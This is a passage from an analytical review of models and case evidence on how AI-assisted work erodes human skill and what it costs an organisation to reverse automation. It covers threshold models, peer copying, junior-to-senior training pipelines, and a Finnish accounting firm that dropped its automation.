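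The gains from AI also push firms towards the collapse point. In Battu's numerical illustration, the AI intensity that is best for society lies below that point, and a firm that gives little weight to its future capacity chooses a higher intensity.

Unaided performance can warn that a collapse is near. Near a fold, a system takes longer to recover from small shocks, so each measurement resembles the one before it more closely. Ritchie and colleagues show how to use this autocorrelation to estimate how long a system can stay beyond the threshold. In Battu's model, a small dip in capacity halves in about 0.24 time units without AI and in about 1.04 units at an AI intensity of 0.5. A manager who tested staff without the AI every quarter could in principle see performance taking longer to recover after a bad quarter. This works only if AI use increases gradually, because a firm that automates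 everything at once jumps past the collapse point without going through the period of slower recovery.

### AI that gives people more practice

The threshold matters only if AI reduces practice, and the size of α depends on how people use the AI. With α at 0.3 instead of 0.6, full use of the AI still leaves practice at 0.55, capacity settles at 0.71 and the window never closes. With the other values unchanged, the window stays open for any α below 0.35. If AI increases exploration, α is negative. At α = −0.1, full use raises practice to 0.95 and capacity to 0.99, which is above its level without AI. If the AI is withdrawn, people return to their former capacity and have nothing to relearn.

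Battu contrasts systems that give the answer first with systems that, before recommending anything, ask the user for a diagnosis, produce several alternatives and have the user evaluate them. Both designs could yield similar output today while moving users' capacity in opposite directions. A fair test would give both designs the same AI model and later compare the teams on unfamiliar tasks without AI. Direct evidence is thin. Battu cites a 2026 *Nature* study by Hao and colleagues whose title reports that AI tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus. Battu notes that a narrower choice of topics would fit the paper's theoretical model but would not by itself show that capacity had fallen.

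### A learner who keeps choosing the AI

People can also end up without skill when rebuilding has no threshold. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner with skill θ who delegates a share p of the tasks to an AI of skill θa:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θa)²]

The learner gains skill from the tasks they keep and loses it through delegation at a rate set by Δ. The squared terms are expected errors, and the learner delegates more whenever the AI's error is smaller than their own. κ sets how quickly they change how much they delegate.

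If p, the share of tasks delegated, is fixed, skill settles at a single level. If the learner adjusts p, there are two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. A rising curve in the plane of skill and delegation separates the starting points that lead to each outcome. With θa = 0.5 and Δ = 2, a learner who starts at skill 0.5 ends with no skill if they initially delegate more than a third of the tasks, and reaches full skill if they delegate less. A better AI lowers the curve, so less delegation is enough to lose the skill. In an example with invented data, the AI's skill is 0.8, and a learner at 0.70 who delegates only a fifth of the tasks is on the side of the curve that leads to no skill.

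This loss is easier to reverse than the one in Battu's model. If an employer takes the AI away, p is zero and skill grows at θ(1 − θ)², which is positive for any skill above zero, so recovery is always possible. Relearning takes longer the longer the automation has lasted, but the increase slows over time. After a long time T under full delegation, skill is about 1/(ΔT), and each tenfold increase in T adds only about 2.3 time units to relearning, in the model's rescaled time. The learner could relearn the skill but is unwilling to, so a ban on the AI would restore it.

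If the AI stays available, retraining has to get people past the threshold curve, or they drift back to full delegation. Huang and Vishnoi consider three ways to move the curve itself: learners cut their reliance faster when the AI does worse than they do, learners take the loss of skill into account when deciding whether to delegate, or teachers penalize AI-written work that they detect. Each enlarges the set of starting points that lead to full skill. Learning from the AI's answers helps less, because it raises the lowest level that skill falls to but doesn't remove the low-skill outcome.

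Early results mislead here too, because a learner who starts out less skilled than the AI may do better with it at first. Huang and Vishnoi prove that this advantage ends for good no later than the moment when the same learner, working alone, would have overtaken the AI. A better AI can delay that moment. They say it would count against their model if a learner's estimated side of the curve did not predict later unaided performance, or if early reliance had no effect on later skill among learners who started equally skilled.

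## People who copy one another: how long a temporary advantage must last

The learners in Huang and Vishnoi's model compare the AI with their own ability. At work, people also watch how their colleagues are doing, and this can mislead them. A programmer who sees an expert do well without AI may stop using it too, then find that they have lost their own skill. Lambiotte models a population of people who copy one another in this way, and works out how long a temporary advantage of AI must last for people to keep using AI after the advantage ends.

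### How the model works

Each person works either with AI or without it. Work without AI is worth the person's skill s, which runs from 0 to 1. AI-assisted work is worth a benefit b, which is the same for everyone. If b is 0.6, AI-assisted work is worth 60% of a full expert's unaided work. Skill follows Caosun and Aral's law with two separate rates. It rises towards 1 at the relearning rate λH when the person works without AI, and falls towards 0 at the forgetting rate λA when they work with it.

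People reconsider how they work at a rate λR. They look at one colleague at random and, if that colleague works the other way, copy them with probability

½ + (β/2)(colleague's earnings − own earnings)

β measures how much earnings matter, and Lambiotte sets it at 0.8. A person copies a colleague who earns 0.4 more two times in three, and one who earns 0.4 less one time in three. Copying transfers the way of working but not the skill. A user who copies an expert non-user starts again with whatever skill they have left.

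Lambiotte measures time in intervals between these decisions and suggests a week as an example. The figures below use that interval. The default relearning and forgetting rates are both 0.2 per interval, so skills adapt over about five weeks.

The share of people using AI, x, then changes according to

dx/dt = λR·β·x(1 − x)(b − mH)

where mH is the average skill of the people who currently work without AI. Adoption grows when AI pays more than these people earn on average. The skill of the AI users does not appear in the equation, because their earnings do not depend on it.

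### Why adopting and returning have different thresholds

In a population of experts, everyone earns 1. The first person to try AI earns b, so the habit spreads only if b is above 1. The speed of forgetting doesn't affect this condition, because nobody has forgotten anything yet.

Suppose everyone has used AI for so long that no one has any skill left. The first person to stop earns nothing initially. Their skill then grows as 1 − e^(−λH·t), which makes them more attractive to copy each week, but each week they may give up and return to AI. Anyone who copies them also starts with no skill. The population returns to unaided work only if each non-user converts, on average, more than one user before giving up. Lambiotte shows that this happens exactly when a lone non-user's skill, averaged over the time they go without AI, is greater than b.

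At the default rates, the threshold for the benefit b is 0.32. Lambiotte's equations imply that at this value a lone non-user converts one user on average. At b = 0.6, a lone non-user stays a non-user for 1.6 weeks, has an average skill of 0.26 in that time and converts 0.57 users on average, so non-users disappear. To test the threshold, Lambiotte simulated 20 unskilled non-users among 10,000 unskilled users. Their chance of bringing AI use below one half fell to zero as b rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

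Experts therefore adopt AI only when its payoff is higher than that of expert work, but users give it up only when its payoff is less than about a third as high. When AI's payoff is between 0.32 and 1 times that of expert work, a population keeps whichever way of working it already has. Without forgetting, both thresholds would be 1, and the population would switch back as soon as AI became the worse option.

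### What relearning and forgetting each decide

The return threshold depends on how fast people relearn, not on how fast they forget, because the lone non-user has already lost all their skill. Doubling the relearning rate from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, while changing the forgetting rate from 0.1 to 0.4 has no effect on it.

When earnings have little influence on copying, the threshold is ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is twice the relearning rate divided by the rate at which people reconsider. A population would return at a benefit of 0.6 if ρ were at least 1.5, which would require people to relearn nearly four times as fast as in the default case. People who reconsider less often also return more easily, because a lone non-user who keeps to a decision longer regains more skill.

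Between the two thresholds, a population tips over more easily when people forget faster. With b at 0.6 and skills that have had time to settle, the tipping point is 71% of people using AI if the forgetting rate is 0.1, 59% if it is 0.2 and 48% if it is 0.4. When people forget faster, those who stop using AI return with less skill, so the non-users are a less convincing example to the rest.

Training that speeds up relearning can therefore make a return possible where it was not before. AI tools that keep their users mentally engaged slow forgetting. Lambiotte expects these tools only to delay the point at which a population becomes locked in, without changing either threshold.

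### How long the advantage must last

For the main experiment, Lambiotte adds exploration, meaning that people ignore their colleagues and choose at random in 2% of their decisions. This represents newcomers, curiosity or a tool that is briefly unavailable. Without exploration, a population of experts would never adopt AI because they would have no AI user to copy. Exploration narrows the range in which both outcomes are stable from 0.32–1 to 0.48–0.82.

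Each run starts with 10,000 people and a benefit of 0.6, at which about 3% of them use AI. The benefit then rises to 1.2 for a set number of weeks, as it might during a period of low prices, and falls back to 0.6. A run counts as locked in if more than half the people still use AI 400 weeks later. Lambiotte ran 20 simulations for each duration. None locked in when the higher benefit lasted 15 weeks, 30% did at 16 weeks, and all did at 17 weeks or more. On the weekly clock, the critical duration, at which half the runs lock in, is about four months.

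While the benefit is 1.2, even experts gain from switching to automation, and those who switch start to forget. Some later copy a non-user and go back to working alone with much less skill than before, which lowers the average skill of non-users. Once the benefit returns to 0.6, adoption falls only if that average is above about 0.6. The average recovers in time if the higher benefit lasted 15 weeks, but if it lasted 17, the non-users have too little skill to be worth copying.

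Lock-in happens sooner when people forget faster. Lambiotte varied the forgetting rate while holding the relearning rate at 0.2, and found that the critical duration is roughly 9.1 + 1.4λR/λA.

| Forgetting rate per week | Weeks for unpractised skill to halve | Critical duration in weeks | Value from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13.9 | 37 | 37.1 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 21 | 23.1 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 16 | 16.1 |
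| 0.4 | 1.7 | 13 | 12.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 11 | 10.9 |

The formula is a fit to these five points, with no derivation. Lambiotte interprets the constant part as the time the small initial group of users needs to grow and the rest as the time skill takes to fade, but the fit cannot separate the two. The growth time depends on how many people explore. Reducing exploration from 2% to 0.5% of decisions raises the critical duration from 16 to about 24 weeks and makes the outcome of runs near that length harder to predict.

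A half-life of three and a half weeks is short for a skill. In *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a decay curve to an older meta-analysis of 53 studies and obtained half-lives of about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. In the model, a half-life of 48 days corresponds to a forgetting rate of 0.1 and a critical duration of 21 weeks, and a half-life of 106 days to a critical duration of roughly 40 weeks. If accuracy takes 6.5 months to halve, as in the meta-analysis of procedural skills, the formula gives a critical duration of more than a year, though this is outside the range that Lambiotte simulated. However, people who forget slowly probably also relearn slowly. If they relearn at a rate of 0.1 too, the return threshold falls from 0.32 to about 0.19, so lock-in takes longer to happen but is harder to undo.

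How often people reconsider, here once a week, matters as much as the forgetting rate. If they reconsidered once a month and skills adapted over five months, the same simulation would give a critical duration of 16 months.

Lambiotte also tested gradual change, in which the benefit of AI rises from 0.1 to 1.2, stays there for 300 weeks and then falls back at the same pace. When the rise and fall each take about two years, half the population uses AI when the benefit reaches 1.11, and half has gone back only when it falls to 0.19. When the change is extremely slow, the two values are 0.86 and 0.45. People do not return quickly when the benefit falls quickly, because they need time to find a non-user to copy and to relearn the work.

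The critical duration is the point after which people no longer choose to stop using the AI. It differs from the budget window and the recovery window, which behave for each person as they do in Caosun and Aral's model. The cost of relearning levels off, here at five weeks of expert output, and the recovery window never closes. An employer who withdrew the AI after 17 weeks, or 17 years, would get the skill back in a few months.

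### Why average skill does not predict the outcome

Two workplaces can have the same share of AI users and the same average skill and still end up in opposite states. Suppose that in both, 70% of people use AI, 60% are experts and the other 40% have no skill. In the first workplace, all the non-users and 43% of the users are experts. In the second, 20% of the non-users and 77% of the users are experts. With a benefit of 0.6 and no exploration, the two workplaces fall on opposite sides of the boundary that Lambiotte found in simulations, so everyone in the first gives up AI and everyone in the second ends up using it. At this average skill, the outcome changes when about 68% of the non-users are experts.

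People can only copy what they see. An expert who works without AI shows colleagues that unaided work pays, but an expert who uses AI earns the same as any other user, so their skill is hidden. That skill still matters because some users will return to unaided work, but it fades in the meantime. Near the boundary, a unit of skill held by a non-user counts about three times as much as a unit held by a user. The ratio is about 2.5 when the forgetting rate is 0.1 and about 5 when it is 0.4.

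The spread of skill among non-users has a smaller effect. The least skilled non-users have the most to gain from AI and start using it first, which raises the average skill of those who remain. Lambiotte tested two ways of forecasting where a simulated population would end up when 60% of people used AI at the start. The best cutoff on average skill was right in 81% of runs, while equations that tracked the average and spread of skill in each group separately were right in 97%.

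An organisation that tests its staff without AI would therefore learn little from a single average score. It would need separate results for people who still do the work by hand and for recent adopters, who have had less time to forget. The second workplace in the example is a realistic danger if the best people adopt a new tool first, because average skill then stays high for a while and the remaining non-users look less skilled.

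### How similar output can remove the lock-in

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, published a model of the same kind a month before Lambiotte, who had developed his independently. Their model also includes crowding: AI-assisted work loses value as more people use AI, because the results are similar. They write its value as b − cx, where c is the strength of crowding and x is the share of people using AI. As AI use spreads, skill loss makes AI more attractive and crowding makes it less attractive, so lock-in can occur only if the effect of skill loss is stronger.

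Lambiotte's version shows most simply how crowding affects the return threshold. The first AI user among experts faces no crowding, so the adoption threshold stays at 1. When everyone uses AI, each user gains only b − c, so the return threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.32 + c. If c is above 0.68, the two thresholds cross and lock-in disappears. Users and non-users then coexist, and the share of users rises and falls smoothly with the benefit b.

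Much weaker crowding would still undo the main experiment's result. With c at 0.15 and the same 2% exploration, both outcomes are stable only when the benefit is between 0.610 and 0.845. A benefit of 0.6 is just below that range, so the population would eventually return to unaided work however long the boost had lasted, though probably slowly. The 16-week figure therefore applies better to work whose value does not depend on originality, such as processing claims, than to writing or design.

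Frigerio and colleagues argue that crowding depends on how varied the AI's ideas are. In one of their examples, where ρ is 1, people's ideas spread evenly over a very large number of types, while AI-assisted ideas spread evenly over only eight. Users then stop using AI once its benefit falls below 0.79. If the AI's ideas cover twenty types instead, crowding is weaker, which makes the AI better to use but also gives users less reason to stop, so they stop only below 0.65. The adoption threshold hardly moves, from 0.96 to 0.95. These comparisons hold everything else fixed, though a more varied AI might also be worth more from the start.

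They also compare a simplified population, in which everyone has the average skill, with one in which each person has their own skill level. Both outcomes are stable for benefits between 0.33 and 0.92 in the simplified population, but only between 0.79 and 0.96 with individual skills at ρ = 1. People who work without AI are more skilled than average, so unaided work stays attractive even when many others have lost the ability. Models that track only the average can therefore overstate lock-in considerably. When people rarely change how they work, however, the population splits into experts and people with almost no skill, so an organisation that avoids lock-in may still depend on a small group of experts.

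Frigerio and colleagues note that a temporary rise in the benefit can have a permanent effect, but they do not calculate how long it must last. They also use a single rate for relearning and forgetting, so their model cannot show that the two have separate roles.

Their model allows users to keep a minimum level of skill. In Lambiotte's model, a user's skill eventually falls to zero, so slower forgetting only delays the loss. If users keep some skill permanently, a person who stops using AI has less to relearn. With crowding at 0.25 and ρ at 1, lock-in disappears once users keep about 47% of full skill. Whether an engaging tool removes the danger or only postpones it therefore depends on whether users' unaided performance levels off or keeps falling, and a study would have to follow them for several half-lives to find out.

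### Limits of the model

Lambiotte did not calibrate the model against data, so the 16 weeks illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. The existence of two stable outcomes is more robust than the exact numbers. It holds when people copy only colleagues who earn more than they do, but weakens when AI helps skilled people more. In one test, the range in which both outcomes are stable narrows from a width of 0.24 when AI is equally useful to everyone to 0.05 when a full expert gains an extra 0.4 from their skill.

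Frigerio and colleagues explain how to estimate ρ from two measurements, the half-life of an unpractised skill and the time for which people stick with a way of working. With a half-life of 50 days, ρ is about 0.014 if people decide every day and around 1 if their decisions last several months. A cheaper check needs only one round of unaided tests and a record of who uses AI. In a population that has settled, the skill gap between non-users and users should equal

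Var(s)/[(1 − η)x(1 − x)]

where Var(s) is the variance of skill across all staff and η is the minimum skill that users keep. If half the staff use AI, the variance is 0.06 and η is zero, the gap should be 0.24. A very different gap would suggest that skill does not follow the assumed law, or that the population has not settled.

The model also assumes that everyone meets everyone, but in a real firm people mostly see their own team. A team that keeps working by hand might preserve its skill because its members copy one another, while a lone non-user in another department would give up working by hand. Neither paper simulates such groups, so it is unclear whether they would lengthen the critical duration or only make it differ between departments.

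The model's most important assumption is probably that nobody looks ahead. At a benefit of 0.6, a person who has forgotten everything earns more without AI than with it after four and a half weeks of practice, and has made up the earlier loss after about eleven. Anyone who planned three months ahead would go back to working without AI, but in the model almost everyone gives up within a few weeks because they compare only current earnings. An employer who paid people through the first eleven weeks could break the lock-in at little cost.

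Foresight would not solve the problem if the skill belongs to a group. In *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), firms that buy AI services from abroad anticipate having to renew the contract. But each firm treats the country's shared stock of human skill as beyond its influence, so together they make it more expensive to return to local work.

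## Retiring experts and redesigned work

Reversing automation can also cost more when experts retire without successors and managers redesign the surrounding work, even if no worker forgets any skills. Other firms' decisions also affect whether reversal is worthwhile.

### How juniors stop becoming seniors

In *The Capability Transfer*, Ina Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's one-worker model to a firm with juniors and seniors. In 2022, half of the firm's tasks are codified, meaning that documents and past examples show how to do them, and juniors do these tasks. The other half are tacit and need judgement that people acquire only through experience. A senior is anyone with at least 90% of full skill, the level that tacit work requires. Juniors join at 20% and learn by working without AI. One senior in twenty retires each year, and before AI arrives just enough juniors qualify to replace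 them.

AI takes over codified tasks first, so juniors practise less. The tool's vendor also learns from many firms at once and gradually extends the tool to tasks that used to be tacit. Catrinescu assumes that people become seniors only through unaided practice on work that the tool does not cover. The number of new seniors each year is therefore proportional to

n(1 − u)(1 − c)

where n is the number of juniors, u is the share of their work that they give to AI, and c is the share of the firm's tasks that the tool covers. By 2035, in the baseline run, this product is 36% of its 2022 value. If juniors did all their work by hand, it would be 98%. Almost the whole loss therefore comes from juniors delegating their own tasks, which a manager can change, and very little from the tool's growing coverage, which a manager cannot.

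The number of seniors at a firm today depends on how many people it trained in each earlier year. Catrinescu uses a dynamic model for this reason, since a static one cannot represent how long a firm has been automated. Suppose three firms use the same tool for the same tasks and train 36% as many seniors as before. If 5% retire each year, a firm two years into automation still has 94% of its seniors, compared with 75% after ten years and 60% after twenty. A model based only on current AI use would give all three the same reversal cost.

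### Why output falls late

In the baseline, the firm has 32% fewer seniors by 2035, but the effect is small because AI also reduces the number it needs. The firm loses no output until 2032, when the number of seniors drops below the requirement. Juniors then take on some of the tacit work, at less than half the quality. The loss is 1.5% of the firm's work by 2035 and 9% by 2050. Meanwhile, the firm saves 21% of its wage bill in 2035.

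Capacity for work the tool does not cover falls much sooner. Catrinescu measures this capacity as the number of seniors multiplied by the uncovered share of tasks, and it is down 41% by 2035 and 53% by 2050. The paper's summary gives a range of 41 to 79%, but the 79% is for 2050 in a different scenario, where AI is stronger and juniors delegate everything to it.

This measure is a poor guide to reversal cost because it also falls when the tool improves. The tool's wider coverage explains part of the 41% drop, since uncovered work shrinks by 13%. If the firm switches the tool off, all the work comes back, and output depends on how many people the firm has and how skilled they are. A team that had ten seniors and about fourteen juniors in 2022 has 6.8 seniors and thirteen juniors in 2035, and the juniors' average skill has fallen from 0.73 to 0.39. If its tasks were the same as in 2022, this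 team would produce about 60% of its former output on the first day without AI. The juniors would close half of their skill gap in 2.3 years, but closing half of the gap in senior numbers would take 14 years at the old rate of training.

Catrinescu comes closest to simulating a reversal with a shock in 2040, such as a new regulatory regime, after which the tool no longer covers a quarter of the firm's tasks. In the baseline, the firm is still losing 16% of its work twelve years later. In a variant where the tool learns from the firm's own seniors, the loss peaks at 15% and then falls to 5%, mainly because the tool relearns the tasks. An organisation that had given up the tool would not have that help.

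| Scenario | New seniors a year in 2035 (2022 = 1) | Year when senior numbers have halved | Output lost in 2035 | Output lost in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.36 | 2051 | 1.5% | 9.1% |
| Tool learns from the firm's own seniors | 0.31 | 2037 | 0% | 2.0% |
| AI agents do nearly all junior work | 0.00 | 2035 | 6.5% | 26.4% |
| Juniors do a fifth of uncovered work without AI | 0.59 | Not by 2052 | 4.1% | 4.7% |

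The first two rows differ only in the capture rate, the speed at which seniors' judgement passes into the tool as they correct and approve its output. Catrinescu calls this the model's least identified parameter. No published series measures it, and the baseline sets it to zero on the assumption that most firms discard their seniors' corrections. Raising it cuts the output loss in 2050 by more than three-quarters, but the number of seniors halves 14 years earlier. A firm that teaches its tool well therefore appears to do better while automated but finds it harder to reverse the automation.

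Two simplifications affect these figures. Seniors in the model never lose skill, although they use AI too, so all the skill loss comes through the training of juniors. The model also assumes it makes no difference which seniors leave. Catrinescu suggests that a firm that shrinks through resignations loses its most marketable seniors first, and that these tend to be the people who can train others. Two firms could therefore lose the same number of people and face quite different reversal costs.

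### From missing seniors to a reversal cost

*The Capability Transfer* does not calculate R(T), but its rule for senior numbers gives the part that comes from retirement. Let a fraction r of seniors retire each year, and suppose that training stops completely when the machine arrives. After T years, a share e^(−rT) of the seniors remains. The firm then switches the machine off and trains as many people a year as it used to, so the gap closes at rate r. The senior output lost, in years of the whole group's work, is

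R(T) = (1/r)(1 − e^(−rT))

This is the formula for one worker who forgets, with the retirement rate replacing both the forgetting and relearning rates. Continuing training at a fraction p of its old rate multiplies the cost by 1 − p.

| Years of automation | One worker who forgets at 0.3 a year | Seniors retire at 0.05 a year, no training | Seniors retire at 0.05 a year, 36% of former training |
|---|---|---|---|
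| 1 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 2.79 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 3.17 | 7.87 | 5.04 |
| 30 | 3.33 | 15.5 | 9.9 |
| Ceiling | 3.33 | 20 | 12.8 |

The costs in the first two columns are similar at first. Forgetting is almost complete after ten years, whereas retirement goes on raising the cost for decades. An organisation with long careers has the highest maximum cost because it replaces lost staff slowly. Reversal exceeds a budget of one year's senior output after about a year of automation.

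The firm can reduce this loss by training more people than before. If it trained people at twice the old rate after ten years without training, it would return to full strength in 6.6 years and lose 1.2 years of senior output instead of 7.9. But it would need twice as many training places, with 40% fewer seniors to supervise the trainees.

The formula is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that junior practice produces new seniors without delay. By Catrinescu's figures, a new recruit needs 10.4 years to reach senior level. If a firm recruits nobody for three years and then switches the machine off, it still has its normal number of seniors that day. The gap appears about seven years later, when the first of the missing recruits would have qualified. Each of them would have worked as a senior for 20 years on average, so the firm loses three years of the senior group's output. This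 loss is close to the 2.8 years in the table, but a count of seniors on the day of reversal would not show it.

In this model, recovery is always possible because juniors can learn through practice alone. If they do need a teacher, recovery becomes impossible once the last senior able to teach them leaves.

### Whether junior work really makes experts

So far the evidence covers only the first step, the fall in junior hiring. Catrinescu cites US payroll data showing that, by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment in the euro area to a cooling economy, and the OECD finds that the role of language models appears limited. Some firms plan to hire more juniors.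 IBM, for example, announced that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure future senior staff.

Automation would cause a shortage of experts only if entry-level work is what produces them. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) shows that a delayed fall in the number of senior evaluators, the people who judge whether work is good, appears in any model where entry-level jobs feed the senior ranks, but not in models where people acquire knowledge separately from junior work. In Garicano's (2000) model of knowledge in organisations, for example, people pay to learn, and automating routine problems may even make it more worthwhile to learn how to handle the exceptions. *Execution and Evaluation* proposes testing this by checking whether fields that lost their entry-level jobs first later have weaker judgement among mid-career staff.

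Firms might also train people on the machine's output. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes such a career in call centres, from handling calls to dealing with escalated cases, then evaluating quality, designing the AI's conversations and finally supervising operations. The paper leaves open whether firms will invest in such ladders or just hire fewer juniors. Catrinescu also leaves open whether juniors who work through a tool and bear the consequences of its mistakes gain the same competence. Reversing automation requires people who can do the work without the machine, which is a stricter test than running it well. Someone who has spent five years correcting an AI's replies may be an excellent supervisor and still be slow at answering customers alone.

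Expertise can also suffer when every junior keeps a job. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models novices who each work for one expert and leave with that expert's level of skill. When machines take over some entry-level tasks, the best experts need fewer novices, and the others learn from weaker experts. Output rises at once, but compared with a path without automation it then shrinks in every generation by the factor

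(1 − Δ/(N − I))^θ

where N − I is the amount of novice work in each project, Δ is the part of it that machines take over, and θ measures how unequal experts' skills are. With Ide's illustrative values (1.7, 0.5 and 0.5), the factor is 0.84, a loss of 16% per generation. The immediate gain of 68% is gone after three generations.

This loss is not a reversal cost as defined here. Skill in the example still grows by about 10% per generation, instead of 30%, so people who took the work back would produce more than the firm did on the day it automated, but permanently less than they would have without automation. The result also depends on experts not using the time they save to run more projects. If they did, the best experts could end up with more novices than before, and growth would speed up.

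Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, describe entry-level tasks as the "curriculum" through which workers become managers. In their model, if people can learn a great deal on the job, the economy has two possible long-run states, one with limited automation and much learning, the other with extensive automation and little or no learning. Cheaper technology improves the first state but pushes the second towards a "human-capital trap", in which machines do all entry-level work and nobody learns. The model compares long-run states, so it shows that an economy could be stuck but not how many years of automation that would take.

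### Lock-in that follows breadth

Reversal can also become dearer because a firm has automated more tasks. Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, adds a cost of technological lock-in to a model in which tasks lie on a line from 0 to 1, with the ones that suit machines best at the start. Machines perform every task up to a point z\*, which is the breadth of automation. Task z adds a lock-in cost of z0 + z^η, so with η above zero the later tasks cost more. The total is

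Φ = γ[z0·z\* + z\*^(η+1)/(η + 1)]

where γ measures how prone institutions are to lock-in. Tritsaris uses γ = 0.3 and η = 2 in the baseline and sets z0 to zero, so that Φ = 0.1z\*³. The cost is 0.0125 with half the tasks automated and 0.1 with all of them. Doubling the breadth multiplies it by eight.

The formula does not include time, and Tritsaris explicitly assumes that the cost of each task stays constant. An insurer that automated half its tasks twenty years ago therefore bears the same yearly cost as one that did so last month. In the simulations, the cost rises over time because breadth, z\*, increases steadily in every scenario except a benchmark without growth. If breadth grew by 5 percentage points a year from zero, Φ would be eight times as high after ten years as after five. If the firm then stopped automating new tasks, Φ would stop rising.

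Applying this to reversal requires a further assumption. In the model, Φ is the output lost to keeping the system flexible while automation lasts, and reversing automation does not incur it. It seems reasonable that a system that is costly to keep flexible is also costly to leave, but Tritsaris neither models that nor fits the cost to data.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, assume instead that lock-in accumulates. In their model, dashboards, staffing and exception procedures adapt to the machine, and its fit with them grows each period in proportion to the share of tasks it performs. Ten years with half the tasks automated then creates as much lock-in as five years with all of them automated. If a firm's breadth of automation stops growing, its cost of return stays constant under the first assumption but rises linearly under Shu and Wei's. Neither paper tests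 these predictions, but a firm could do so by estimating the cost of return every year for a process whose level of automation has not changed.

### Redesigned work

Redesigning work may make the cost of reversing automation rise in jumps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a firm that chooses which steps of a workflow to give to AI and whether to let it carry out several in a row. As the AI improves, the best arrangement stays the same for a while, then changes abruptly when a longer chain of steps becomes worthwhile. Each reorganisation gives the AI more steps at once.

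The paper does not study reversal, but undoing a chain of AI steps probably works in the same way. At a claims desk, for example, AI might read each claim, an officer check its reading, and AI then draft a letter. If the desk later links the two AI steps, the officer sees only the finished letter. To return the reading to people, the desk has to restore the officer's check, the form on which the reading was recorded, and the rule for who receives it. Two more years of use without reorganisation might add nothing to these costs, while a redesign done in one afternoon could double them. The number of reorganisations since people last ran the process by hand would then predict the cost of reversal better than the time elapsed.

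Evidence on the size of these steps is mostly indirect. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) notes that little research has worked out how firms should carry out redesign. It also warns that rare cases and outages disrupt a workflow in which nobody clearly owns the errors. Outages could supply some of the missing measurements, because an organisation that has to work by hand for a day finds out which forms, permissions and handovers no longer exist. If it recorded how many hours it took to restore manual work after each outage, it could see whether that number grew gradually with time or jumped after each redesign.

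### When other firms automate too

A firm that is still able to rebuild its human team can lose its reason to do so. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a local service economy in which each firm either keeps a human team that uses AI or lets AI replace part of the team. A human team earns more from each extra customer, but the firm must pay its wages even when customers are few. Those wages also fund much of the town's spending on local services, so as more firms automate, the market shrinks until it no longer covers a full team's payroll. The gain from rebuilding a team therefore falls, while the one-time cost, which includes recruitment, training and lost organisational know-how, stays fixed.

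Firms that look only at current profits keep or rebuild their teams while the share x of firms with full teams is above a tipping point x\*, and automate below it. Suppose that firms get a chance to reorganise at a rate ρ and that everyone who gets one automates. The share then falls as x0·e^(−ρt) and reaches the tipping point after

(1/ρ)·ln(x0/x\*)

If all firms start with full teams, the tipping point is one half, and firms reorganise every three years on average, the share of firms with full teams falls to the tipping point in 3 × ln 2, or 2.1 years. Banerjee and Wang do not make this calculation, which assumes that the decline happens. In their model, firms have no reason to start automating while every other firm has a full team. Even if firms expect others to automate, the decline can sustain itself only from a share of about 0.93 or lower, assuming that firms discount the future at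 5% a year. Starting from 0.85, the share falls to one half in 1.6 years.

Firms that look ahead may still rebuild their teams after the tipping point if they expect others to do so, because the market will then grow. With the same 5% discount rate and no rebuilding cost, such a recovery remains possible until only 7% of firms have full teams, 7.7 years into the decline. A positive rebuilding cost shortens that period, and whether firms recover within it depends on their shared expectations.

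In Banerjee and Wang's central illustration, both outcomes, firms keeping their teams and firms automating, are possible only if automation replaces between 36% and 39% of a team. Below that range firms keep their teams, and above it they automate, whatever other firms do. This narrow range shrinks further if wages fall when firms automate, or if displaced workers quickly find other local jobs and so keep spending.

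## Organisations that switched their automation off

The best-documented reversal took place at a Finnish IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees, which also keeps accounts for other companies. In 2015 it stopped using a specialised accounting program, and its accountants then struggled to do the program's work themselves. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen et al., 2018) describes the firm under the pseudonym AccComp.

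### The work and the evidence

The program handled fixed assets, which are things a company keeps for years, such as buildings, machines and cars. Accountants spread the cost of each item over its life as depreciation. Finnish companies may record depreciation in their accounts without yet claiming it for tax, so their accounts and tax records can differ. If nobody adjusts for the difference each year, it accumulates and becomes hard to trace. AccComp's accountants entered each item's price and a depreciation plan, and the program calculated the depreciation for both records and filled in copies of the tax forms.

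The researchers found the case by chance. In November 2016 they interviewed 13 accountants and managers about automation in general, and some of them mentioned that the firm had gone back to partly manual work. By April 2017 the researchers had carried out 18 interviews with 16 people, including two at the company that sold the program. Only three of the 16 had used both the old system and its replacement. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) covers the same firm and extends the evidence to 25 interviews, the last in September 2020, so the two papers document a single reversal.

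The 2018 paper gives the automation's duration as "over a decade", but the 2023 paper dates the program's arrival to 2008, which makes it seven years, and describes the largely manual work that came before. The 2023 account is more detailed and probably right. How much the difference matters depends on what causes the reversal cost. If people forget and relearn at Caosun and Aral's illustrative rate of 0.3 a year, the loss rises only from 2.9 years of output after seven years of automation to 3.2 after eleven, because little skill is left to lose. If the cost comes from experts who retire at 5% a year without successors, the loss rises from 5.9 to 8.5 years of output.

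### What the accountants could no longer do

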